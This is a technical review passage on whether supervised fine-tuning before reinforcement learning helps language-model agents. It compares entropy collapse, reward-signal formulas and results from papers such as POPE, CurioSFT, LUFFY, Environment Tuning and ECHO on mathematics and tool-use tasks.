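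Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, give formulas for this. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p and the reward is 1 or 0, then for groups of g attempts:

share of groups without a signal = p^g + (1 − p)^g

average variance of the rewards in a group = p(1 − p)(g − 1) / g

Both depend on the success rate at each task, which an average over tasks can hide. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their attempts across ten tasks. One varies its approach and succeeds half the time at every task. The other nearly always takes the same approach, which works on five tasks and fails on the other five.

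| | Varied agent | Repetitive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on tasks 1–5 | 50% | 99% |
| Success rate on tasks 6–10 | 50% | 1% |
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Groups of 8 with a signal | 99.2% | 7.7% |
| Average variance of rewards | 0.219 | 0.009 |

The two agents would score the same on a test of average accuracy, but RL would get a signal from almost every group of the varied agent's attempts and from only about one in thirteen of the other agent's groups.

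The repetitive agent does have some advantages. It has mastered five tasks, where more varied attempts would be of little use. Its 7.7% share of useful groups is also about ten times that of an agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts at every task. If the starting model almost never succeeds, a cold start can therefore give RL more to learn from, even if it makes the model's attempts much less varied.

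### Hard mathematics problems

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) studied the case where a cold start ought to help most. They collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had failed in all 128 attempts, along with human-written solutions. The model used no tools.

Fine-tuning on the human solutions for several passes made the model memorise them and left it with low entropy, which then hampered RL. The researchers also tried a gentler cold start, in which they gave the model the opening of a human solution, let it finish the problem, and fine-tuned it on its successful attempts. When they ran RL from this checkpoint, entropy collapsed and stayed low, and the model solved practically no more of the hard problems than with direct RL.

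Their own method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), uses the same openings without training the model to reproduce them. During RL, half of the prompts for hard problems include the opening of a solution and an instruction to continue from it. The other half contain only the problem. The table shows success on the hard problems when the prompt contains only the problem.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
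|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Cold start on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Cold start on openings finished by the model | 5.1% | 24.5% |
| Direct RL | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% |

It is unclear whether the scores in the two cold-start rows were measured before or after RL. Qu and colleagues introduce these methods as SFT followed by RL, but later describe RL after SFT as a further experiment. If the scores were measured before RL, they are weak evidence, because a model can get worse during SFT and still finish ahead after RL. The training curves are better evidence because they clearly show RL starting from the fine-tuned model.

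The demonstrations were also a poor match for the model's own way of reasoning, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that a cold start often works well with high-quality expert reasoning. Their result is evidence against the type of demonstration they used more than against cold starts in general.

In the same experiments, practice on easy problems did not make up for poor coverage of hard ones. Adding 256 easier problems to direct RL lowered single-attempt success on the hard set from 13.6% to 8.2%, and adding about a thousand lowered it to 2.2%. The researchers attribute this to "ray interference", in which RL keeps improving on problems that already earn rewards, which hinders learning on those that don't. Part of the drop may reflect the smaller share of hard problems in training. However, when the prompts included the openings of solutions, the model still reached 14.0% with about a thousand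 easy problems added.

### When the better checkpoint finishes worse

Aphale and Liu measured how the length of SFT affects later RL in code generation, again without tools. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, saving checkpoints after one to almost six passes through the data. They then trained each checkpoint with 400 steps of the same RL, and repeated everything with three random seeds. The last two columns give the share of problems the model solved at least once in ten attempts.

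| Passes of SFT | Entropy before RL | Success rate before RL | Best result during RL | Result after RL, from more samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint with the highest success rate before RL gave the worst result afterward, so success rate before RL was a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint.

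The size of the effect depends on the measurement. In the best results during RL, measured with 20 samples per problem, the first checkpoint was 32.5 points ahead of the last. In the evaluation after RL, which used 128 samples per problem, it was only 4.4 points ahead, and the best checkpoint was 9 points ahead of the last. In that evaluation, RL had also lowered the ten-attempt score of every version, by 6.7 points for the first and 14.8 for the last. So RL itself reduced the range of problems the model could solve, and long SFT made the loss larger.

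DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did not show the same reversal. Its entropy before RL also fell by more than half as SFT went on, from 0.399 to 0.185, yet every version improved slightly under RL and finished between 84% and 88%. Aphale and Liu attribute the difference to the success rate. With groups of eight, more than half of the groups give no signal once the success rate falls below 8.3%. The DeepSeek versions all started RL at 35% or higher. The longest-trained Qwen model started at 18.7% but had fallen to 2% by step 200 of one run, when about 85% of its groups would give no signal.

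The similarity among attempts better explains why the Qwen model didn't recover than why its success rate fell from 18.7% in the first place. Similarity alone doesn't lower the average success rate, so something else must have caused the fall. Every version had at least one pass of SFT, so the study provides evidence about how long to run SFT but not about whether to use it at all.

### Preserving variety during SFT

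If the loss of variety is the problem, SFT that avoids it should lead to better RL. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, tested this on mathematics without tools. One option they tried was adding an entropy bonus to the SFT loss. A small bonus did almost nothing, a large one pushed the model toward random text, and a moderate one raised entropy without improving accuracy.

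CurioSFT trains the model partly on a flatter version of its own predictions. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model, with its temperature raised to spread probability more evenly across tokens. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At a temperature of 1.5, these become about 0.79, 0.17 and 0.04. The order stays the same and the least plausible token remains unlikely, whereas an entropy bonus pushes all tokens towards equal probability. CurioSFT flattens the predictions more where the model is already uncertain, such as at a point where it might try another approach, and less where it is stating a fact.

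The researchers fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, then ran 500 steps of RL. They compared CurioSFT with ordinary SFT and with three other SFT variants that aim to limit overconfidence or drift. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Preparation | Entropy before RL | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL |
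|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct RL) | 0.15 | 21.2% | 47.3% |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.31 | 48.5% | 53.7% |
| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4% | 54.4% |
| PSFT | 0.32 | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3% | 56.2% |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0% | 58.7% |

RL added 7.7 points after CurioSFT and 5.2 after ordinary SFT, so half of CurioSFT's final 5-point lead existed before RL. CurioSFT also beat ordinary SFT by about 2 points after RL on two other models, one Qwen and one Llama.

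### Does low entropy cause the weaker results?

The CurioSFT results fit the idea that variety helps RL, but not a simple rule that more entropy is better. GEM left the model with the most entropy but ranked third, while PSFT ranked second with almost the same entropy as ordinary SFT.

SFT does not always lower entropy. Wang, Gu and colleagues describe a rapid fall in entropy during SFT, yet the fine-tuned model still had twice the entropy of the base model. The base model had the lowest entropy of the models compared and the worst result after RL. *ASTER*'s cold start on long tool-use trajectories also raised entropy. Demonstrations can introduce approaches that the starting model rarely tried, so the effect on entropy depends on how varied the demonstrations are and how long the model trains on them.

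Falling entropy can also be a sign of learning, since a model that has found the right tool call should give it most of the probability. To show that low entropy is harmful, an experiment would have to change entropy while holding the model's knowledge and success rate fixed, and none of these projects quite does that.

In Aphale and Liu's study, entropy before RL correlated with the best result during RL at +0.69 across 15 runs. The success rate before RL was a slightly stronger predictor, at −0.75. Neither correlation establishes a cause, because both measures change as SFT goes on, along with other things such as how much the model has memorised. The entropy measure also covers only the first token of the model's response. The checkpoint with 3.8 passes had higher entropy than those with 1.9 and 2.9, but did worse than either.

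Direct attempts to restore entropy have mostly failed. Aphale and Liu repeated the longest SFT with label smoothing, which reserves a little probability for every possible token. The success rate before RL rose to 60%, but the ten-attempt score during RL peaked at 21.4%, the lowest peak in the study. A ten-attempt score can't be lower than the single-attempt success rate, so unless the two measurements aren't comparable, RL must have badly damaged this model within the first 50 steps. The researchers conclude that entropy is necessary but not sufficient, and say that rescuing a collapsed checkpoint would provide stronger evidence of causation.

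Qu and colleagues had similar trouble when they stopped SFT early to avoid memorisation. The model had high entropy but couldn't reason reliably in either its own style or that of the human solutions. Adding an entropy bonus to direct RL made entropy grow out of control without making more problems solvable. Random variation in wording doesn't produce the mix of successes and failures that RL needs.

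Wang, Gui and colleagues, in *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent's reasoning can also drift toward generic templates that have little to do with the task. Entropy looks normal because the wording still varies. For example, an agent might begin every task with a promise to proceed carefully, worded differently each time. The paper therefore separates variation between attempts at the same task, which this agent has plenty of, from variation that depends on the task, which it lacks.

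Entropy may still be a useful warning sign when a developer compares checkpoints from one SFT run, but it is a poor target to optimise and a poor basis for comparing a cold start with direct RL.

### The papers behind RepoNavigator's explanation

The RepoNavigator paper cites three 2025 papers to support its claim that SFT limits exploration. None of them trains an agent to use tools, and none provides much direct evidence about exploration.

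*Beyond Two-Stage Training* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares direct RL on mathematics with SFT on DeepSeek-R1 demonstrations followed by RL. The two methods tied at 32.2% on Qwen2.5-3B. Direct RL scored higher on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (21.8% to 18.9%), while SFT followed by RL scored higher on Qwen3-8B-Base (45.5% to 42.9%).

The researchers say that SFT can trap a model in "local optima", meaning solutions that no small change improves. They infer this from Qwen3-8B's scores, which they say were worse with the cold start on two harder tests, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. But their table shows this only for OlympiadBench (39.6% with the cold start, 42.4% without). The cold-start version scored higher on Minerva Math (38.2% against 36.0%) and on AIME 2024.

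Their evidence for other drawbacks is stronger. On Qwen2.5-3B, SFT followed by RL took 12.3 hours, twice as long as direct RL, mainly because SFT had taught the model to write very long answers. On code and science questions, which were not part of the training, the cold-start model averaged 24.8%, compared with 32.6% for the base model and 35.4% after direct RL.

In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) studied forgetting by training models on the card game from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* and then testing them with different values for the picture cards. Llama-3.2-11B's success under the changed rules peaked at 17.5% early in SFT and fell to 9.0% by the end, and RL brought it back to 15.4%. Qwen2.5-7B lost less and recovered almost completely. These recoveries suggest that RL can undo much of the damage from moderate SFT, but when SFT went on for too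 long, RL could no longer repair it. This is a good reason to keep a cold start short, though every RL run began from an SFT checkpoint, so there is no comparison with direct RL.

*The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025) concerns models that reason about images. SFT on long reasoning helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B with hard questions but hurt it on easy ones, while RL brought steady gains at every difficulty level. Combining the two traded one method's strengths for the other's. This supports RepoNavigator's finding that a cold start may bring no extra benefit, but not RepoNavigator's explanation for that finding.

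### How direct RL breaks down

When direct RL fails, the model can seem unable to learn even though it has kept its skill. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on 300 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, the function-calling test. In one task, the agent has to check the price of a flight, book it, fetch the invoice and post about the trip, asking for the user's password when it needs one. The agent earned a reward of 1 only if it got the whole interaction right.

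Under direct RL, the reward for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct suddenly dropped because the model began misusing control tokens, the special markers that open and close a tool call or end the model's turn. At first, the model wrote either well-formed calls or ordinary replies. Then pieces of tool-call markup appeared in the replies. Eventually, most outputs contained only a marker that opens a tool call, followed immediately by one that ends the turn.

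To check whether the model had lost its skill, the researchers tested it on ACEBench, another benchmark of tool use with unfamiliar tools. They ran the benchmark once in the training format and once in ACEBench's own format.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | BFCL tasks | New tools, familiar format | New tools, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.5% | 31.6% | 26.0% |
| Direct RL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.8% |
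| SFT only | 16.8% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| SFT, then RL | 17.3% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| SFT on failed tasks between rounds of RL | 20.0% | 21.6% | 8.8% |
| The same, with written reflections | 25.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% |

After direct RL, the model scored zero in the familiar format but nearly matched the untrained model in the new one. It could still choose and fill in tool calls when the prompt didn't lead it to the corrupted markers. However, the skill that survived was mostly in making single calls. Both models scored zero on the multi-turn part of ACEBench in the new format, so there is no sign that the collapse hid a multi-turn skill learned through RL.

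A cold start kept Qwen2.5 stable during RL, but RL then added only half a point to its score. SFT on a different set of tool-use examples gave the same final score, which suggests that training on well-formed tool calls mattered more than training on these tasks.

The other model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored zero after RL despite the cold start. It had scored 12.5% before training and 20% after SFT. Hao and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch in the prompts. To switch off the model's thinking mode during RL, they inserted an empty pair of reasoning markers before each action, but the SFT examples lacked these markers. A small difference in format between SFT and RL can apparently cancel the benefit of a cold start.

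Alternating between SFT and RL was more reliable. After each round of RL, the researchers collected the tasks on which every attempt had failed, fine-tuned the model on correct solutions to them, and resumed RL. This brought Qwen2.5 to 20.0% and Qwen3 to 23.3%. A second version also trained the model on reflections that GPT-5 mini wrote about its attempts. With this version, Qwen2.5 reached 25.8%, but Qwen3 reached only 19.5%.

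Mixing supervision into the RL updates did not work. Replacing one of eight attempts with a correct trajectory left Qwen2.5 at 1.5%. In another run, two of the eight attempts had a hint in the prompt, and the score fell to zero. Hao and colleagues removed the hint before each update, so the model learned from text that it would have been unlikely to write without the hint. POPE, which seems to conflict with this result, also puts help in the prompt, but it keeps the help there during the update and relies on the skill carrying over to prompts without it.

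The stability came with weaker performance on unfamiliar tools. No trained version matched the untrained model on these tools in either format, and the two versions with a separate SFT phase scored zero in the new format. Alternating SFT with RL reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. A developer who tested only on tasks like those in training would have seen a sevenfold improvement and missed the decline on unfamiliar tools.

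The study trained small models on few tasks, and its main scores come from the last checkpoint, so they don't reflect any improvement a model made before it collapsed. The study also documents the spike in control tokens better than it explains the cause. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue and colleagues stopped a similar breakdown without demonstrations by discarding broken attempts. Hao and colleagues focused on remedies that use correct solutions, hints or written feedback, so their results don't show whether changing the RL algorithm would also have kept their agents stable.

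## Other ways to do the work of a cold start

A cold start may provide something RL needs, but RL might be able to get it another way. If a model given another kind of help does as well as one trained with SFT and then RL, it didn't need a separate SFT phase for that task, though it may have needed the help. An experiment that removes the cold start without replacing it can't show whether other help would be enough.

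A cold start seems to teach the model the format of a tool call, make the first successes likely enough for RL to find, and show the model what a long series of tool calls looks like. Most substitutes address the first two functions. Many also depend on a teacher, whose work goes into the prompt, the reward or the environment instead.

### What help does to a 1% success rate

If an agent must make four tool calls and succeeds in 1% of its attempts, only 8% of its groups of eight attempts will contain a success.

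A worked example in the prompt could help with the format. If only 5% of attempts have every call in the right format, and a fifth of those succeed, the success rate is 1%. If the example raises the well-formed share to 90%, and a fifth of those still succeed, the success rate becomes 18%. An expert prefix, the first part of an expert's trajectory, shortens the task instead. If the four calls are equally hard, a 1% success rate means the agent gets each one right about 32% of the time, so starting after two correct calls raises its chance of success to 10%.

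| Help during RL | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Groups of 8 with both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 8% |
| Worked example in the prompt | 18% | 80% |
| Prefix of two correct calls | 10% | 57% |
| Prefix of three correct calls | 32% | 95% |
| A full demonstration in place of one attempt | 1% for the other seven | nearly 100% |

Too much help is as bad as too little, because an agent that succeeds 99% of the time also gets a signal from only 8% of its groups. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts task difficulty to keep the success rate near 50%, where mixed groups are most common.

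The result in the last row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because the demonstration is the only success in 93% of those groups, so the model is mostly imitating. With any of these methods, the agent eventually has to work without the help, so what it learns with an example or a prefix has to carry over.

### Examples in the prompt

Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, trained search agents with three worked examples in every prompt, then two, then none. GPT-5.2 wrote the examples, each showing reasoning, searches and an answer in the required format. A correct answer counted for 80% of the reward and the format for 20%, with a deduction for never searching.

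Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 40.2% on five question sets after this training. O²-Searcher, an agent of the same size that had SFT before RL, averaged 37.3%. Almost all of the lead comes from TriviaQA, where the scores were 72.6% and 59.7%. On the other four sets, the averages differ by 0.4 points. The two agents may have used different search tools, because Ye and colleagues describe theirs as live Google results in one place and as a simple keyword retriever in another.

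They also trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with code. It scored 64.1% on AIME 2024 and 51.7% on AIME 2025. ReTool, which had a cold start, scored 67.0% and 49.3%. The comparison lists both agents under Qwen3-8B, but the ReTool scores are identical to those of the 32-billion-parameter agent that Xue and colleagues compared with *SimpleTIR*, so the two agents probably started from different models. Qwen3-8B had also already been through RL at Alibaba.

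Withdrawing the examples can severely hurt performance. When Ye and colleagues added a stage with one example between the stages with two and none, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on TriviaQA fell from 75.4% to 20.8%. The untrained model scored 40.8% without searching. Ye and colleagues think the extra stage taught the model to stop searching too early, but such a large drop after such a small change could also be due to chance.

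This method still uses a teacher's demonstrations, but three instead of thousands. It needs longer prompts during the first stages and a model that can follow examples, which is one reason Ye and colleagues started from instruct models. It is best for teaching the format of a call, since three short examples can't cover much else.

### Starting from an expert's first steps

*E3-TIR* (Guo, Shi et al., 2026) uses expert prefixes to train agents that search and run code. For each task, the agent makes eight attempts from the beginning and eight that branch off from an expert's trajectory at points where the agent is least certain what to do next. If its best independent attempt scores at least as well as its best branch, the update excludes the branches, so expert help disappears task by task as the agent improves.

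When a branch fails, RL would normally apply its negative advantage to the expert's steps too, even though those steps were good. Guo and colleagues apply it only to what the agent wrote. Without this rule, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, fell from 51.4% to 15.3%.

The prefixes were part of a 50-step warm-up on 4,000 expert trajectories, and 250 steps of ordinary RL followed. The table gives average scores on ten tests of mathematics and question answering.

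| Starting model | Untrained | Direct RL | SFT, then RL | Prefixes, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 26.8 | 43.2 | 44.2 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.7 | 49.0 | 49.9 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 47.8 |

The ordinary cold start used about 52,000 trajectories and added only about 1 point to direct RL. The prefixes added 2 to 3 points more with only 4,000 trajectories. However, the cold start made three passes through its data, and too much SFT can hold back later RL. A short cold start on the same 4,000 trajectories would have been a better test of whether prefixes make better use of them.

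Guo and colleagues didn't eliminate SFT either. Their model had trouble with the required format for code, so they first fine-tuned it on 500 of its own responses, with the markers around the code corrected. They didn't check whether the answers were right. This very small SFT phase taught the format, and the prefixes then helped the model get its first successes.

To explain why prefixes help, Guo and colleagues use the example of an eight-turn task on which the agent gets each turn right 40% of the time. It would complete the task in 0.07% of attempts. With the first six turns provided, it would succeed in 16% of attempts, and 75% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success. The expert trajectories in their main experiments typically had only two or three turns, so the real benefit was probably much smaller.

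*EnvHarness* (2026) moves the prefix into the environment. A language model acting as a designer writes a list of tool calls, which the software runs before the agent begins. The agent never has to imitate these calls, but the method depends on the designer choosing a useful starting point. The designer's instructions include a warning not to make a task impossible.

### Demonstrations inside the RL update

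Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, add whole demonstrations to the groups of solutions that RL scores against each other. In their method, LUFFY, each group contains seven of the model's own attempts and one correct solution from DeepSeek-R1. LUFFY computes each solution's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the solution's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

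If all seven attempts fail, the demonstration gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If four succeed, the demonstration gets +0.375, the same as each of the model's own successes. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the model stops imitating the demonstration. Imitation therefore fades as the model masters a task, without the developer setting a schedule.

A simple version of this learned quickly but soon levelled off at about the performance of direct RL. The reason was that the update for a demonstrated token depended on p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. The model therefore learned very little from tokens it found unlikely, which may be the ones it most needed. LUFFY changes the weight to:

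weight = p(1 − p) × 0.1 / (p + 0.1)²

This raises the weight of a token with a probability of 0.01 from 0.010 to 0.082, and lowers the weight of a token with a probability of 0.9 from 0.09 to 0.009. SFT gives these tokens weights of 0.99 and 0.1, so LUFFY still pushes the model toward unfamiliar tokens much more gently than SFT does.

Yan and colleagues tested LUFFY on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without tools. They used about 45,000 mathematics problems with R1's solutions.

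| Training | Six mathematics tests | Three tests in other subjects | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct RL | 45.5 | 57.3 | – |
| SFT only | 44.1 | 47.5 | 192 |
| SFT, then RL | 48.2 | 44.8 | 1,040 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 616 |
| LUFFY, trained for longer | 50.4 | 61.8 | 1,040 |

LUFFY scored slightly higher than SFT followed by RL in mathematics and 13 points higher in other subjects, and it used 59% as much computing time. SFT had taught the model to write very long answers, which slowed the RL phase. In another experiment, when Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on hard problems, the reward fell to zero under direct RL but rose steadily with LUFFY. Demonstrations can therefore supply the successes that direct RL lacked, without a separate SFT phase.

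The method has done less well with agents. Guo and colleagues tried LUFFY's way of mixing in demonstrations on tool use, and it did worse than training without demonstrations. They suggest that tool use over several turns is hard to learn from whole trajectories at once. Hao and colleagues also failed with a similar mixture. In Guo and colleagues' tests, training on a weighted sum of the SFT and RL losses collapsed, but a similar sum gave Qiao and colleagues their best data-analysis agent when they reduced the weight on imitation over time. For agents, how a developer controls imitation seems to matter more than whether it comes before or during RL.

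Later work uses parts of demonstrations instead of whole ones. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) has the model continue from prefixes it would be unlikely to write on its own, and uses LUFFY as a baseline. Guo and colleagues adopted LUFFY's weighting for their expert prefixes.

LUFFY removes the SFT phase but still needs a stronger model's correct solution to each training problem, the same data a cold start would use.

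### More informative environments

An agent can also learn from error messages that explain what went wrong. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment*, trained agents on 400 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, the function-calling test, with no expert trajectories. Their method, Environment Tuning, has four stages:

1. The agent earns rewards only for following the format and making valid calls, and nothing if it never calls a tool.
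2. It practises the basic tasks, with helpful error messages and a reward for partial progress.
3. Harder tasks join the training, including some that lack a necessary tool or piece of information.
4. The environment goes back to its ordinary error messages.

Training moves to the next stage once the validation score has levelled off and the updates are stable.

The helpful messages contain facts that an agent might otherwise learn from a demonstration. For example, if an agent tries to book a flight before looking up the airport codes, the ordinary environment returns only an error that no route is available. The modified environment returns an error that the codes are invalid, which suggests looking them up first. Another message specifies that a command for deleting files accepts names but not full paths.

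Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 7.0% of the test tasks before training, 17.4% after direct RL and 36.9% after all four stages. The direct RL run also had the reward for partial progress, so the improvement over direct RL came from the stages and the messages. Partial credit was important too, because with a reward only for complete success, the agent scored close to zero on tasks with missing tools or information.

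Environment Tuning does less well in comparisons with fine-tuned models. Lu and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and to two versions of that model that other developers had already fine-tuned for tool use.

| Starting model | Before | After Environment Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.5% | 28.3% |
| ToolACE-2, fine-tuned from it | 38.0% | 47.2% |
| watt-tool-8B, fine-tuned from it | 35.7% | 54.3% |

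The two models with prior SFT finished 19 and 26 points ahead, and each scored higher before Environment Tuning than the ordinary Llama model did after it. Their developers had used far more than 400 tasks, so the resources weren't equal, but the result suggests that a better environment and a cold start each improve performance. The advantage was smaller on unfamiliar tasks. On a web search test, the ordinary Llama model finished at 15%, ahead of ToolACE-2 at 14% and watt-tool at 8%.

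*SEAL* (2026) repeated Environment Tuning and got almost the same score, 37.0%. Its plain RL run, which rewarded only complete success, reached 30.8%, much higher than the 17.4% that Lu and colleagues reported for direct RL. Environment Tuning's lead over direct RL was therefore about 6 points instead of 19.5. Each result comes from a single run. Newer models may also need less help at the start. In *EnvFactory* (2026), Qwen3-4B solved 33.5% of BFCL's multi-turn tasks before training and 41.4% after direct RL.

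Environment Tuning doesn't need expert trajectories, but it still relies on expert knowledge. The reward for partial progress compares the state of the environment and the results of the agent's calls with correct ones after each turn, so someone must work out the correct ones beforehand and understand the tools well enough to write the messages. This may take less work than collecting demonstrations when many tasks share a few tools, but not when each task needs its own environment. Lu and colleagues proposed automating this work as one of the next steps. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) similarly adds hints to users' requests and extra information to tool results, and tests the agents in areas where they had no such help during training.

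### The model's own successes

A developer with no teacher can sample many attempts from the model, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on those. This is still SFT, so a good result would show only that the demonstrations don't have to come from a teacher. It can also take a lot of compute. At a success rate of 1%, collecting 1,000 correct trajectories takes about 100,000 attempts, and most of the correct ones will come from the easiest tasks.

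Ye and colleagues include this method, without any RL afterwards, among their baselines. It averaged 24.6% with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 33.9% with the 7-billion-parameter one. Ordinary SFT scored 17.6% and 20.2%, while direct RL (Search-R1) scored 31.1% and 38.2%. Fine-tuning on the models' own successes therefore worked better than fine-tuning on the standard examples, but using the models' attempts for RL worked better still.

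The method has a weak record as preparation for RL. RepoNavigator's cold start apparently used the model's own trajectories, and Qu and colleagues tried a similar one on hard mathematics problems, but neither clearly improved on direct RL.

A model's own output has two better uses. One is to teach format, as Guo and colleagues did with 500 unchecked responses. The other is to collect the successes after RL, when the model has learned something new, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero and Tang and colleagues did with their trillion-parameter model.

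### Learning to predict what a tool returns

Even an attempt that fails contains information about the environment, such as error messages and the contents of files. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, a project at Microsoft Research, trained agents to predict this text while they learned to use a computer's command line. ECHO adds a second term to the usual RL loss:

loss = GRPO loss on the agent's own tokens + 0.05 × prediction loss on the terminal's output

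The second term gives the model something to learn even when all its attempts fail. It adds almost no computation, because the model already processes the terminal's output during training.

The GRPO term still masks tool output, while the new term trains the model to predict that output regardless of the reward. The new term's weight has to stay small. At 0.1, performance levelled off or declined, and at 0.2, some agents collapsed into behaviour with predictable but useless results.

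Shrivastava and colleagues trained two models, each with and without ECHO. One was Qwen3-8B, and the other was a version of it that had been through SFT on about 15,000 demonstrations from a larger model, GLM-4.6. They call Qwen3-8B a base model, though it is a reasoning model that Alibaba had already post-trained.

| Training | Tasks like those in training | TerminalBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.2% | 1.6% |
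| SFT only | 38.5% | 5.6% |
| Direct RL | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Direct RL with ECHO | 63.7% | 5.2% |
| SFT, then RL | 63.5% | 7.6% |
| SFT, then RL with ECHO | 73.1% | 7.9% |

ECHO without demonstrations matched SFT followed by RL on tasks like those in training. On the harder public test, TerminalBench-2.0, it closed about half the gap between direct RL and SFT followed by RL, but SFT alone did slightly better. These differences are small in absolute terms, since a 5.2% success rate is 23 successes in 445 attempts.

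Shrivastava and colleagues explain this by saying that demonstrations teach two things. One is how a terminal responds to commands, which an agent can also learn by watching the results of its own actions. The other is strategy, such as what to try first and when to stop, which ECHO doesn't teach directly. The last row of the table supports this explanation. Adding SFT to ECHO gained 9.4 points on the familiar tasks and 2.7 on TerminalBench-2.0, so ECHO doesn't replace everything a cold start provides.

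ECHO comes closest to removing demonstrations altogether, because its extra training text comes from the environment. Shrivastava and colleagues still relied on a stronger model to filter the tasks, keeping only those that GPT-5 had solved at least once in 16 attempts.

Prime Intellect's *True Agents Model the World* (2026) describes further tests on programming in Forth, a little-used language, and on web research. The tests don't include a cold start, but they show how sensitive the method is. With a weight of 0.05, the large model GLM-4.5-Air began to get worse on Forth after about 50 steps. With 0.005, it did better than ordinary RL on new Forth problems for most of the run, but its performance dropped suddenly after about 500 steps. In web research, a smaller model began to overfit after about one pass through the data, probably because search results are easier to memorise than to predict.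 Training only on tool output, with no reward, made agents worse at their tasks.

### Long series of tool calls

These methods have been tested least on the third function of a cold start, which is showing the model how to keep using tools. Ye and colleagues allowed at most six searches per question, and Guo and colleagues allowed four tool calls in their main experiments.

Guo and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld and SciWorld, two simulated environments where a task can take 30 turns. On ALFWorld, direct RL scored 86.5%, SFT followed by RL scored 81.5%, and expert prefixes scored 89.0%. On SciWorld, they scored 63.5%, 65.0% and 67.5% respectively. Long tasks therefore don't always require a cold start. But interaction collapse begins when an agent falls back on reasoning alone, and an agent in these environments can't do that because it has to act to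 finish the task.

In mathematics, where the tool is optional, the strongest evidence for a cold start is *ASTER*'s success with demonstrations that contained at least nine tool calls. None of the substitutes has been compared with a cold start of that kind. The closest comparison is from Ye and colleagues, who compared their agent for solving AIME problems with ReTool, but ReTool's demonstrations did no better than direct RL in *ASTER*'s experiment.
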